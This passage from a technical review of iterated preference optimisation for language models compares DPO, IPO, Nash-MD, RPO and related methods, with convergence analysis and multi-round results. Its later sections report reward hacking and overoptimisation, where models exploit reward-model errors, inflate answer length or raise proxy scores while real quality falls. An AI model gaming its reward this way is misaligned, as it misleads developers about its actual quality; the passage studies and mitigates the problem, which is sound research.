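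IPO-MD, Calandriello and colleagues' other method, draws both training responses from the blend. It has the same stopping point as Nash-MD for any κ, though their steps differ when κ is above 0. At the stopping point, the blend is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − κ). Sampling whole responses from the blend is impractical, so in their experiments Calandriello and colleagues blended the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a slightly different distribution.

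Online DPO's stopping point generally differs from the equilibrium. With only two possible responses, the two match only if people prefer each response equally often. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the usual RLHF solution is a stopping point for online DPO.

Calandriello and colleagues compared the methods on article summaries, using a 770-million-parameter model, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Averaged over three runs of each method, online IPO won 61% of comparisons with online DPO, 62% with Nash-MD and 79% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Online IPO was level with IPO-MD, so blending brought no clear benefit. The margin over reinforcement learning is probably inflated, because the researchers chose the other methods' settings and checkpoints by how well they did against that baseline.

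### How sampling and the reference affect iterated IPO

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study IPO and DPO over many exact rounds. The developer chooses two settings, α and λ. The reference for the next round is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α), so α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it with the latest model. A fraction λ of the sampled responses comes from the current model, and the rest from a fixed source.

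Write L for a pair's log-ratio gap relative to the original reference, w₁ and w₂ for the two responses' win rates against the sampled mixture, and β for IPO's τ. Each exact IPO round gives

new L = αL + (w₁ − w₂)/β.

With α = λ = 1, this is DNO's exact update, so the table of eight rounds also describes iterated IPO.

Chen and colleagues analyse a circle in which each answer beats the next with probability ½ + c. If the original reference and the fixed source both write the three answers equally often, that even split is an equilibrium. Models that start near it move away and oscillate if

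α² + c²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

With α = 1 and any responses sampled from the current model, this condition always holds. A larger β slows the movement but cannot stop it. In the example, c is 0.5 (the limit of the range the proof covers) and β is 0.25. Restoring the original reference is not enough, since the left side is still 1.33. Either raising β to 0.5 or drawing half the responses from the fixed source lowers it to 0.33.

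A separate theorem guarantees convergence from any starting point. For this circle, it requires α + 0.87λc/β < 1, which both of those changes satisfy. For K responses with arbitrary preferences, the condition becomes α + λ(K − 1)/(4β) < 1. If there are 1,000 possible responses and samples come only from the current model and a fixed reference, β must be at least about 250. The theorem therefore shows which changes help, but it doesn't give a usable setting for a language model.

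DPO can cycle too. Its stability condition has 16c² in place of c², so it needs a β four times as large for the same local stability. This is because DPO works with the logit of the win probability, and near an even split the logit changes about four times as much as the probability. DPO's solution also depends on which responses the developer samples, unless the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

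### Loss of diversity

Preferences that form a ranking create a different problem. If one of two responses wins 90% of the time, its win rate against any mixture of the two is 0.4 higher than the other's, so exact rounds behave as they do with a fixed reward. If both responses start with equal probability and β = 1, the better response's probability rises to 60% and stays there with a fixed reference, but reaches 98% after ten rounds if the reference moves fully each time. With α = 0.9 it also approaches 98%, because the steps add up to 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.

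Chen and colleagues prove a more general result for responses that can be ranked so that preferences are at least as strong between responses further apart in the ranking. If α = 1 and at least some responses come from the fixed source, the best response's probability approaches 100%. If α is below 1, every response keeps some probability, but the best one can still come close to 100% if β is small or α is near 1. They argue that choosing a more diverse reference cannot prevent this concentration. For α below 1, the update formula suggests a weaker conclusion, because the original reference's log-odds remain in the final result, though the accumulated win-rate differences can outweigh them.

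Sampling from an improving model can speed up the concentration. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, and both beat C 99% of the time. The win rates of A and B differ by 0.025 when 90% of the sampled responses are C, but by 0.225 when 10% are C, so the same loss then separates A and B nine times as strongly. Chen and colleagues prove that this speedup happens under certain conditions on the ranking. Their bound for repeated rounds is less informative about sampling because it contains λ(1 − λ), which is zero when all the responses come from the current model.

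Sampling mostly poor responses can put the wrong answer first. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. If 80% of the sampled responses are C and the rest are split equally between A and B, A's win rate is 58% and B's is 89%, so one round of IPO favours B even though A beats both rivals. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats all the others, some sampling distribution puts it first, but no fixed distribution does so for every set of preferences.

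They also simulated the updates on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses on several qualities. For each prompt, they compared four responses in pairs, choosing a quality at random for each pair, and ran 3,000 rounds. Raising α or λ/β increased the oscillation in 118 circular cases and reduced diversity in 4,924 ranked ones. Because the quality was chosen at random for each pair, these counts do not measure how common circular preferences are among real users. The simulations tracked probabilities for four responses and did not train a language model.

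### Making the latest model settle

DNO's claim of steady improvement is compatible with the cycling result, because each exact model can beat its predecessor even if the sequence of latest models cycles. The convergence guarantee for basic DNO covers only the average over rounds.

An appendix to Rosset and colleagues' paper describes a version aimed at the latest model. It adds a permanent penalty for leaving the original reference, as *REBEL* did in its summarisation experiments. With penalty weight γ, the effective reference has α = 1 − γ/β. Putting this into the cycling condition with λ = 1 shows that the circle's equilibrium is locally stable if

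2γβ > γ² + c²/3.

For c = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, β must be above about 0.86. With a permanent penalty, smaller steps therefore stabilise the latest model, but progress can be very slow. At β = 1, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.7% per round, so halving it takes almost 100 rounds. The formal guarantee for the latest model also requires win rates against a blend of that model and the original reference, as in Nash-MD.

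Instead of this version, the 2024 experiments used a practical algorithm that keeps the model from whichever round does best on validation data. That choice is more reliable when every model is tested against the same opponent than when each is tested against the previous round's model. In the circular example, round 3 would be chosen if the models were tested against the original model, but testing each one only against its predecessor would give no reason to stop.

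## Results after one, two and three rounds

In most published runs, the first round brings the largest gain and later rounds add less. After three rounds, some models are still improving, while others have started to get worse. It is hard to tell how much repetition itself contributes, because a new round often changes the prompts, data or goal as well as the reference model.

### Nemotron-4 340B in 2024

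NVIDIA introduced RPO with Nemotron-4 340B. The model went through supervised fine-tuning, one stage of DPO and then three rounds of RPO, each with a reference reset. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* gives scores for every stage.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, prompt accuracy (%) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
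| GSM8K (%) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| HumanEval (%) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (%) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. Its prompt accuracy is the share of responses that follow every instruction in their prompt. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. NVIDIA used a corrected version of MT-Bench on which scores are about 0.8 lower than on the original.

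The first RPO round brought most of the improvement over DPO, with 91% of the total gain on IFEval, 97% on MT-Bench, 68% on GSM8K and 59% on HumanEval. Only GSM8K and MMLU rose in every round, and MMLU rose by just 0.1 points each time, although NVIDIA writes that the model kept improving with further rounds. The third round left IFEval unchanged and slightly lowered MT-Bench. HumanEval's fall in round two amounts to only four problems, and its rise in round three to eight.

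The improvement over DPO is weak evidence that reward margins help, because NVIDIA changed the data and training setup at the same time. The DPO stage used 160,000 pairs with strictly filtered winners, while RPO used 300,000 pairs and a looser filter. NVIDIA also gave the added fine-tuning loss a smaller weight and searched a higher range of β, from 0.001 to 1 instead of 0.0003 to 0.003. RPO started from a model that had already been through DPO, so some of the gain may come from more training.

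Much of the 16.5-point gain on IFEval may come from the data. NVIDIA built some of its training prompts from the same instruction templates as the benchmark, and a program could check which responses followed the instructions. The technical report does not give the share of such prompts in either dataset. If the larger dataset contained more of them, the IFEval score could have risen sharply under DPO too.

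The technical report describes a single preference dataset for all three rounds, so rounds two and three may have added no new responses. In that case, three rounds, each optimised exactly, would have the same target log-ratio gaps as one round with a third of the β. NVIDIA does not report results for a single round with a lower β, so the small gains in later rounds could come from letting the model move further from its starting point.

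New responses did enter the project through a slower cycle. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model from Mistral, generated the first training dialogues and preference data. NVIDIA used them to train an early version of its own model, which then generated better data for the next version. The later versions surpassed Mixtral. But pretraining continued during this cycle, so each version also started from a stronger base model. The improvement therefore cannot be credited to the new data alone.

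### Three rounds in a controlled test

Sun and colleagues tested repeated rounds more directly in 2025. They trained their 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with KL matching in two three-round runs, one offline and one online. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds with offline DPO. They reset the reference model at the start of each later round. In the offline runs, they also used a new set of responses for each later round, which the judge, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, scored.

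The table gives win rates against the original fine-tuned model, not against the model from the previous round.

| Training | Prompts | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, KL matching, offline | Same source | 75.9 | 85.2 | 90.3 |
| 70 billion parameters, KL matching, offline | AlpacaEval | 79.3 | 88.1 | 92.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, KL matching, online | Same source | 85.7 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
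| 70 billion parameters, KL matching, online | AlpacaEval | 85.5 | 88.0 | 93.8 |
| 8 billion parameters, DPO, offline | Same source | 68.0 | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, DPO, offline | AlpacaEval | 68.6 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

All three runs improved in every round on both sets of prompts. The win rates understate the later gains, because a model that already wins 85% of its comparisons can add at most 15 percentage points. The judge's average score has more room to rise. On prompts from the same source, it rose by 0.28, 0.12 and 0.11 in the three offline KL-matching rounds, by 0.45, 0.07 and 0.07 in the online rounds, and by 0.23, 0.08 and 0.16 in the DPO rounds. In each run, the third round added about as much as the second or more, so three rounds were too few to show where improvement stops.

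DPO used only the order of the judge's scores, not the margins between them, yet its win rate on prompts from the same source rose by 15 points between the first and third rounds. Offline KL matching gained 14.4 points over the same rounds. Since repeated rounds can help without margins, gains from further rounds are not evidence that margins help. The two runs used models of different sizes, so they also do not show which loss benefits more from repetition.

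Chance is unlikely to explain the main trend, because the gains from one offline round to the next were larger than the differences between similar experiments. Win rates after the first offline round were one to three points lower than in similar one-round experiments with prompts from the same source, so differences of that size mean little.

More data is a stronger alternative explanation, because the later offline rounds added 150,000 new prompts to the original 120,000. Sun and colleagues did not train for a single round on all 270,000, which would have helped separate the effect of more prompts from the effect of repeating the training.

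Because the experiment uses one judge for both training and evaluation, the steady rise in scores could come from the model learning to exploit the judge's mistakes rather than from better answers. The experiment shows that further rounds can keep increasing the score a model trains on, but it does not show that people would prefer the third model to the first.

### Online and offline training over three rounds

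After one round, online training was clearly ahead. By the third round, the two versions had almost the same win rate on prompts from the same source, and Sun and colleagues concluded that the gap was shrinking. The trend is less clear in the average scores.

| Online result minus offline result | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, same source (points) | 9.8 | 3.1 | −0.2 |
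| Win rate, AlpacaEval (points) | 6.2 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| Average score, same source | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.075 |
| Average score, AlpacaEval | 0.098 | 0.080 | 0.106 |

On prompts from the same source, the online model's lead in average score fell by about half. On AlpacaEval, the lead was slightly larger in the third round than in the first. By then, both models beat the original about equally often, but the online model either won by more or lost by less. The models therefore appear to converge partly because win rates have an upper limit.

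There is also reason to expect some real convergence between offline and online training over several rounds. In an offline round, the model trains on responses generated at the start of the round, which become less typical of its writing as training continues. Each new round replaces them with responses from the updated model. Three offline rounds therefore refresh the responses twice, while a single round never does and online training uses new text at every step.

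The first online round covered at most 16,000 prompts, compared with 120,000 in the first offline round, but every step had to wait for the model to generate new text. Sun and colleagues recommend repeated online training when a strong reward model or an automatic checker is available, though their own results make the offline version a reasonable choice for achieving a high win rate after several rounds.

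### Rounds with right and wrong answers only

A reward of either 0 or 1 doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used such a reward in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* to train Llama 2 70B Chat on problems with known answers. Their method, often called "Iterative RPO", is unrelated to NVIDIA's RPO.

For GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems in every round. A solution scored 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning. Pang and colleagues made ten pairs per problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. They trained on these pairs with the DPO loss plus the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct solution, with the fine-tuning loss divided by the solution's length. Each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference.

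Every pair has a reward margin of 1, so margin matching would also have given every pair the same target. Accuracy still rose over several rounds on GSM8K, and in separate experiments on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

| Test | Start (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Round 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
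| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |

These results avoid two of the problems in Sun and colleagues' test. Every round used the same training problems, and the model's answers were checked against known ones, so no reward model could inflate the scores. The gains still shrank quickly. On GSM8K, the four rounds removed 39%, 18%, 14% and 3% of the errors remaining at the start of each round. The last gain is about seven test problems, which could be due to chance.

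Pang and colleagues tested whether two rounds helped only by providing more training pairs. They repeated the first round with twice as many pairs per problem and reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two normal rounds. The extra pairs therefore account for 1.7 of the 4.9 points that the second round added. Rosset and colleagues similarly found that training DNO on all the pairs in one pass gave a lower AlpacaEval win rate than training it in three rounds. These comparisons are good evidence that new responses and a new starting point provide some benefit beyond that of extra pairs.

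Adding the fine-tuning loss to DPO mattered more than the later rounds. On GSM8K, the first round reached 61.8% with plain DPO on the same pairs, 11.3 points lower than with the added loss. Rounds two to four together added 8.5 points. On MATH, plain DPO left the model at 12.4%, no better than before training. Comparisons of iterated methods can therefore depend heavily on a detail of the loss unrelated to margins or repetition.

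The starting model scored 70.7% on GSM8K when the most common of its 32 answers to each problem was counted, close to the 73.1% that a single answer reached after one round. The first round may therefore have mainly taught the model to be more consistent in giving answers it could already find. But the accuracy of the most common answer also rose, to 88.2% after three rounds and 88.7% after four, so training also helped the model solve problems on which its most common answer had been wrong.

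Pairs became scarcer as the model improved, because a problem yields pairs only if the model gets it wrong at least once. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. In the later GSM8K rounds, Pang and colleagues made the sampling more random to try to get enough wrong answers.

### RPO in later NVIDIA models

NVIDIA compared repeated RPO with repeated DPO while developing Nemotron-H, a family of models released in 2025. The comparison used a standard Transformer and a hybrid that replaced most of the attention layers with Mamba layers, which process long texts more efficiently. Both were experimental models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data.

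NVIDIA tried several rounds each of DPO and offline RPO, and found only marginal differences between them. The best Transformer came from three rounds of RPO, and the best hybrid from two rounds of DPO. The two final models scored about the same on most benchmarks, for example 7.9 and 8.0 on MT-Bench. These results do not favour either loss, and the best number of rounds may depend on the model. *REBEL*'s lead of 7 to 8 points over iterative DPO in summarisation is better evidence for using margins over many rounds, although that comparison used very different values of β for the two methods.

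NVIDIA nevertheless used RPO for the family's 8-billion-parameter chat model. After supervised fine-tuning, mainly on code and mathematics, the model was trained with offline RPO on general prompts and then on instructions like those in IFEval. The final stage used pairs of the model's own responses, added safety data, and a larger reward scale η, which gave better benchmark scores. If this stage used KL matching, as Nemotron-4 did, a larger η would have brought the loss closer to DPO, because more of the target preferences would have been nearly certain.

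*Llama-Nemotron* describes three reasoning models from the same year, and NVIDIA trained each of them differently in the preference stage.

| Model | Parameters | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 8 billion | Two rounds of offline RPO |
| Super | 49 billion | Two rounds of online RPO |
| Ultra | 253 billion | GRPO |

Super showed the clearest gain, with two online rounds raising its Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1. The training scores came from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, so unlike in Sun and colleagues' test, the evaluation did not simply reuse the training reward. NVIDIA reports no score after the first round, so the gain from each round is unknown. It also reports no comparison with DPO or another online method, so any effective way of training on those scores could have produced the 19-point gain.

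All of Super's other benchmarks improved except IFEval, even though the prompts and the reward model were not specialised for mathematics, coding or science. NVIDIA suggests that the training helped the model use knowledge it already had. It also found that training for Arena-Hard tended to lower IFEval scores, and vice versa. NVIDIA merged checkpoints to balance the two in the released model, which scored 88.3 on Arena-Hard and so kept the gain from the RPO rounds.

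Nano's first round taught the model to turn its visible reasoning on and off as instructed, and the second used the model's own new responses to improve instruction following. Over both rounds, its IFEval score rose from 69.9 to 79.3 with reasoning on and to 82.1 with reasoning off. Its score on the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 51.6% to 47.1% with reasoning on, but its score on a set of 500 problems rose from 94.4% to 95.4%. These results show that a second RPO stage can add a new skill, but they are only weak evidence about the effect of repeating the same training, because the two rounds had different purposes.

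For Ultra, NVIDIA followed the same general process as for Super but replaced RPO with GRPO. The model generated eight responses to each prompt and trained for 30 steps, compared with 500 steps per round for Super. It reached 87.0 on Arena-Hard. The two models differ too much in size and earlier training for this comparison to test the algorithms.

*Llama-Nemotron* gives no reason for the change, but a practical one is plausible. NVIDIA had already built a GRPO system large enough for Ultra's reasoning training, which took about 140,000 GPU hours. Reusing it for a short preference stage would have avoided building a second system.

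The switch from RPO to GRPO changed how training used the reward scores, but it kept the size of reward differences instead of replacing the scores with binary labels. Under GRPO, a response that scores far above its group's average gets a stronger update than one just above it. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores in the group, which makes the updates less sensitive to the reward scale. Sun and colleagues point out that online KL matching has a similar effect when it converts scores into probabilities.

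### Runs that peak or continue past round three

The steady rise in Sun and colleagues' test depended on labels that were correct by definition, because the same judge supplied the labels and measured the result. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) studied training with some wrong labels. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues for three rounds of DPO, as a baseline for a method that blends earlier models into the reference model. After each round, the model generated new responses and the reward model UltraRM labelled the winners. They then reversed a fixed share of the labels at random.

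The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge.

| Labels reversed | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

With no reversed labels, the model improved in every round, as it did in Sun and colleagues' test. With 10% or 30% reversed, it peaked in round two. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and the model stayed close to its starting point. At 70%, most labels are wrong, and each round made the model worse.

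Fu and Xue's main results use the 10% setting. Their test has only 1,000 prompts, so the fall from 61.5% to 59.7% could be chance. Other measures show a clearer decline between rounds two and three:

- The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4.1 Nano's own responses fell from 28.7% to 23.4%.
- On prompts from UltraFeedback, which the model had not trained on, the win rate against the starting model fell from 57.4% to 51.1%.
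- UltraRM's average score fell from 0.621 to 0.589, almost back to the 0.582 of the starting model.

UltraRM had chosen the winners before the random reversals, so the last result shows a fall in the score used for training. In Sun and colleagues' runs, the training score kept rising through round three. The model here therefore did not improve its training score while becoming worse by other measures. The experiment covers one small model with about 12,000 training examples, and the best number of rounds could differ for a larger model or dataset.

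Training can last longer when a program can check the results. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) applies Pang and colleagues' loss to mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language whose software verifies each proof. A model with 7 billion parameters rewrites correct proofs to make them shorter, more modular or less dependent on named results from the library. In each round, it writes several versions of every proof. A version that works and improves on the original is preferred to one that fails, and if two versions succeed, the one with the larger improvement is preferred.

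This method ranks responses by the size of an improvement, so it can form useful pairs from two correct proofs, which a right-or-wrong reward cannot do. The loss still uses only which response won. Each round also mixes new proofs with proofs from earlier rounds. Pang and colleagues had trained only on the latest responses and suggested that reusing older ones might help. Ahuja and colleagues credit the mixture with preventing collapse and allowing steady improvement over many rounds.

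That result still depends on what the program measures. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but counting its steps or named results does not show whether mathematicians would find it easier to read or maintain, so Ahuja and colleagues call their measures proxies. They also test the model after each round and stop when the average improvement on the test set levels off. If they use the same test set for the final score, that score will be slightly too favourable.

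Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, ran up to six rounds of DPO on a different task. They trained a model to reconstruct a text from an activation, the list of numbers with which another language model represents that text internally. For each activation, the model wrote eight reconstructions, and a reward based on their content determined which were better. Each later round started from the model trained in the previous round and used it as the reference.

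Qwen3 32B answered questions about the original text using only the reconstruction, then graded the answers from 0 to 1. These grades were part of the training reward and also the main test score. Zhao and colleagues chose the best round on separate validation data. The table also gives the share of highly repetitive outputs, in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

| Source of the activation and model that reads it | Score before DPO | Score after round 1 | Score in chosen round | Repetitive outputs before DPO (%) | Repetitive outputs in chosen round (%) |
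|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, read by the same model | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.608 (round 4) | 0.6 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, read by Qwen3 4B | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 (round 4) | 1.5 | 36.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B, read by the same model | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.587 (round 4) | 0.3 | 55.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B, read by Qwen3 4B | 0.411 | 0.503 | 0.638 (round 5) | 0.5 | 30.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B, read by Qwen3 0.6B | 0.325 | 0.410 | 0.520 (round 5) | 2.4 | 22.9 |

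In these runs, the first round produced only 35% to 44% of the total gain in score. But the later rounds also made the writing much more repetitive. When Mistral Small read its own activations, more than half of the outputs in the chosen round were highly repetitive, compared with 30% after round one and almost none before DPO.

A repetitive reconstruction can still contain the facts needed to answer a question, so the score may rise even as the text becomes harder to read. The outputs also became longer. For Llama reading its own activations, the average length rose from 27 to 49 words, which gave the question-answering model more text to draw on. The choice between round one and round four therefore depends on whether a developer wants the most recoverable information or a readable reconstruction.

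## Why later rounds stall or do harm

The model may exploit errors in the reward model, write longer answers that are no better, produce responses too similar to compare, or exaggerate one of its existing tendencies. When win rates are used as rewards, circular preferences can also make the model cycle. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

### Reward overoptimisation

Reward overoptimisation means continuing to raise a learned reward model's score after the responses stop improving. Reward hacking, which Sun and colleagues saw within a single round when they used a learned reward model, usually leads to it.

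Further rounds may correct the reward model's errors, because a developer can collect new labels on the latest model's responses and retrain the reward model on the kind of text it had been misjudging. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the current model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one in place of a human annotator. A smaller, 70-million-parameter reward model learned from these labels. A 410-million-parameter Pythia model then trained against the small reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO. The large reward model's scores on responses to 2,000 unseen instructions served as the measure of true quality.

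Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but some remained in every version of the method. In the first round, the true score collapsed once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the original each time kept a positive true score even at high divergences. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds.

The reward model worked best when trained on every label collected so far. This was partly because the combined set was larger, with 4,000 pairs by the fourth round. But the newest 1,000 pairs alone also gave much better results than the first 1,000, so labels on recent responses are especially useful. Averaging the scores or the parameters of successive reward models did no better than using the latest model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched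 training on the combined data by the fourth round.

Results also depended on which parameters each round started from. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. Models that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two and never recovered, with an average true score no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting partway between the previous round's initial and final parameters. Scores then improved steadily but stayed below those from restarting, and the worst runs did not recover.

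Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, got good results by continuing from the latest model and resetting the reference, probably because their model was in better condition at the end of each round. Their reward model was trained on far more pairs, and one of their runs had much shorter rounds. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps against a reward model trained on 1,000 pairs, with a KL penalty weight of only 0.0001, so the model had often deteriorated before the next round began, and continuing from a deteriorated model keeps its faults.

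Margin matching carries the same danger, because both methods aim for a high score minus a KL penalty, and online squared matching is itself a reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO-type methods also overoptimise. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) measures this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a "golden" reward model as the standard. When the KL penalty was weak, earlier remedies were not enough to prevent a decline in the golden score, but the paper's reweighted version of DPO stayed closer to the reference model and avoided the decline.

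The fix transfers less well to margin matching because it relied on new labels. Sun and colleagues used the same reward model in every round, so nothing corrected its errors. Retraining the reward model could also change the spread of its scores, which would change every target in margin matching. Wolf and colleagues rescaled scores to the same mean and variance before comparing reward models, and margin matching would need a similar correction before each round. Wolf and colleagues also used very small models, so the number of useful rounds could be different for a large one.

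### Growing length

A small bias towards long answers can compound when each round samples from the previous round's model. Suppose response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, and the reward model adds 0.05 to the reward for every extra 100 words. This bias is hard to notice in a single comparison because it gives the longer of two equally good answers only a 51% chance of winning.

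With β = 0.1, an exact round multiplies the probability of each response by exp(0.005 × its number of words), which raises the mean length from 300 to 350 words. Later rounds leave the mean at 350 if they keep the original reference, but each adds another 50 words if the reference resets every round. This growth speeds up if lengths vary more as the mean rises. For example, if the standard deviation stays at a third of the mean, the first three rounds add 50, 68 and 97 words.

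Actual biases can be much larger than this. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a model trained with DPO labels its own responses using its implicit rewards. In the first round, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Adding a length penalty to the reward changed the average difference to −21 characters.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalty in the loss instead:

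−log σ(βΔ + α · (winner's length − loser's length)).

This is ODPO's loss with a negative offset when the winner is longer. They set α to 0.02 per token. At the start of a round, a winner that is 100 tokens longer than the loser then has a weight of 0.12, and one that is 100 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.88, whereas DPO gives both 0.50. With many labels per pair, the target is the reward margin minus α times the length difference. Margin matching can produce the same target by subtracting 0.02 per token from each response's score.

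Liu and colleagues trained OpenChat 3.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, for three rounds, using a reward model with 34 billion parameters to choose the winners. The table gives results on AlpacaEval against a preview version of GPT-4.

| Training | Win rate (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 17.7 | 1,376 |
| Round 1 | 30.5 | 29.4 | 2,058 |
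| Round 3, no penalty | 57.6 | 45.5 | about 5,600 |
| Round 3, penalty from round 2 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 2,045 |

Without the penalty, the answers grew to about four times their original length and contained meaningless repetition. The penalty lowered the raw win rate but raised the length-adjusted win rate by 5 points. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of the first round because the leading models on AlpacaEval also wrote answers of about 2,000 characters, so they chose the length partly to suit the benchmark.

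Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *AIPO* that training a model on its own responses makes its answers longer than training it on responses from an existing dataset. They trained Mistral 7B for one round of DPO and ranked all the responses with the same small reward model, PairRM. The average answer on AlpacaEval had 1,623 characters after training on UltraFeedback's responses and 2,198 after training on the model's own. When they divided a fixed number of pairs among more rounds, benchmark scores improved but answers became longer still. SimPO divides log-probabilities by length to counter this bias, but it gave much longer answers than the other losses they repeated over several rounds.

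Their remedy uses the reference model's own preference. Write s for the reference model's log-odds of writing the winner rather than the loser. The main part of the AIPO loss is

−log σ(βΔ − αβs),

and the full loss adds the ordinary fine-tuning term. A long response usually has a lower probability than a short one, so s tends to be negative when the winner is longer. With β = 0.1, α = 0.5 and s = −20, for example, the pair starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.50. The loss also weakens the update when the reference model favours a response that really is worse, which is where correction matters most.

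AIPO improved quality more clearly than it reduced length. Shen and colleagues compared it with SPPO, an iterative method that approximates a Nash equilibrium. For Llama 3 8B, AIPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 46.2%, against 38.8% for SPPO, and its answers were slightly shorter. For Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, its win rate was higher by 1.1 and 3.8 points, but its answers were longer. Shen and colleagues also picked the best round by its Arena-Hard score, which favours AIPO on that benchmark.

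### Shrinking contrast

A stronger model writes fewer bad responses, so two of its samples are less likely to differ much in reward. In the earlier example, there are two possible responses whose rewards differ by 1, and half of all sampled pairs initially contain one of each. After one, two and three exact rounds with a reset reference and β = 1, this share falls to 39%, 21% and 9%. The average margin falls with it, since the other pairs contain the same response twice.

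Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured the effect in self-rewarding training, where a model scores its own responses and trains with DPO on the best and worst. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between chosen and rejected responses, as judged by GPT-4o mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the texts became more alike. In Shen and colleagues' data, the average similarity between chosen and rejected responses was 0.86 for pairs of a model's own responses and 0.64 for pairs from UltraFeedback.

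The effect on training depends on the loss. Suppose a typical scaled margin shrinks ninefold, from 1.8 to 0.2. At the start of a round, when the implicit margin is zero, the slopes are:

| Loss | Margin of 1.8 | Margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| KL matching | −0.36 | −0.05 |
| Squared matching | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The full gradient is the product of this slope, β, and the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. So if the representations converge, the DPO gradient vanishes even though the slope stays at −0.50. Shen and colleagues suspect the opposite problem, that DPO pushes too hard on pairs whose responses are nearly the same.

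Near-copies give almost no gradient, because whatever the two texts share mostly cancels, but two equally good answers in different words can still give a large one. DPO then trains on a difference that has little to do with quality. The theorem treats text as a smooth function of its representation, which is only roughly true. According to *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025), shared text also makes it more likely that both responses lose probability.

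Small margins also make the labels less reliable. If the reward model's error on a margin has a standard deviation of 0.5, it misranks about 1 in 6,000 pairs with a true margin of 1.8, but about 34% of pairs with a true margin of 0.2. In Fu and Xue's experiment, a model trained with 30% of its labels reversed peaked in round two. Even if the reward model gets no worse, its labels can become that noisy as the responses become harder to tell apart.

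Margin matching handles near-ties better in principle, because a near-tie has a small target and gets a small update. If the margins are accurate, training slows because there is little left to improve. But when all the margins shrink together, the Adam optimiser's rescaling largely restores the size of the updates, and the reward model's errors make up a growing share of each one.

To restore the contrast, Wang and colleagues bring in responses from older and newer models. Each round has four steps:

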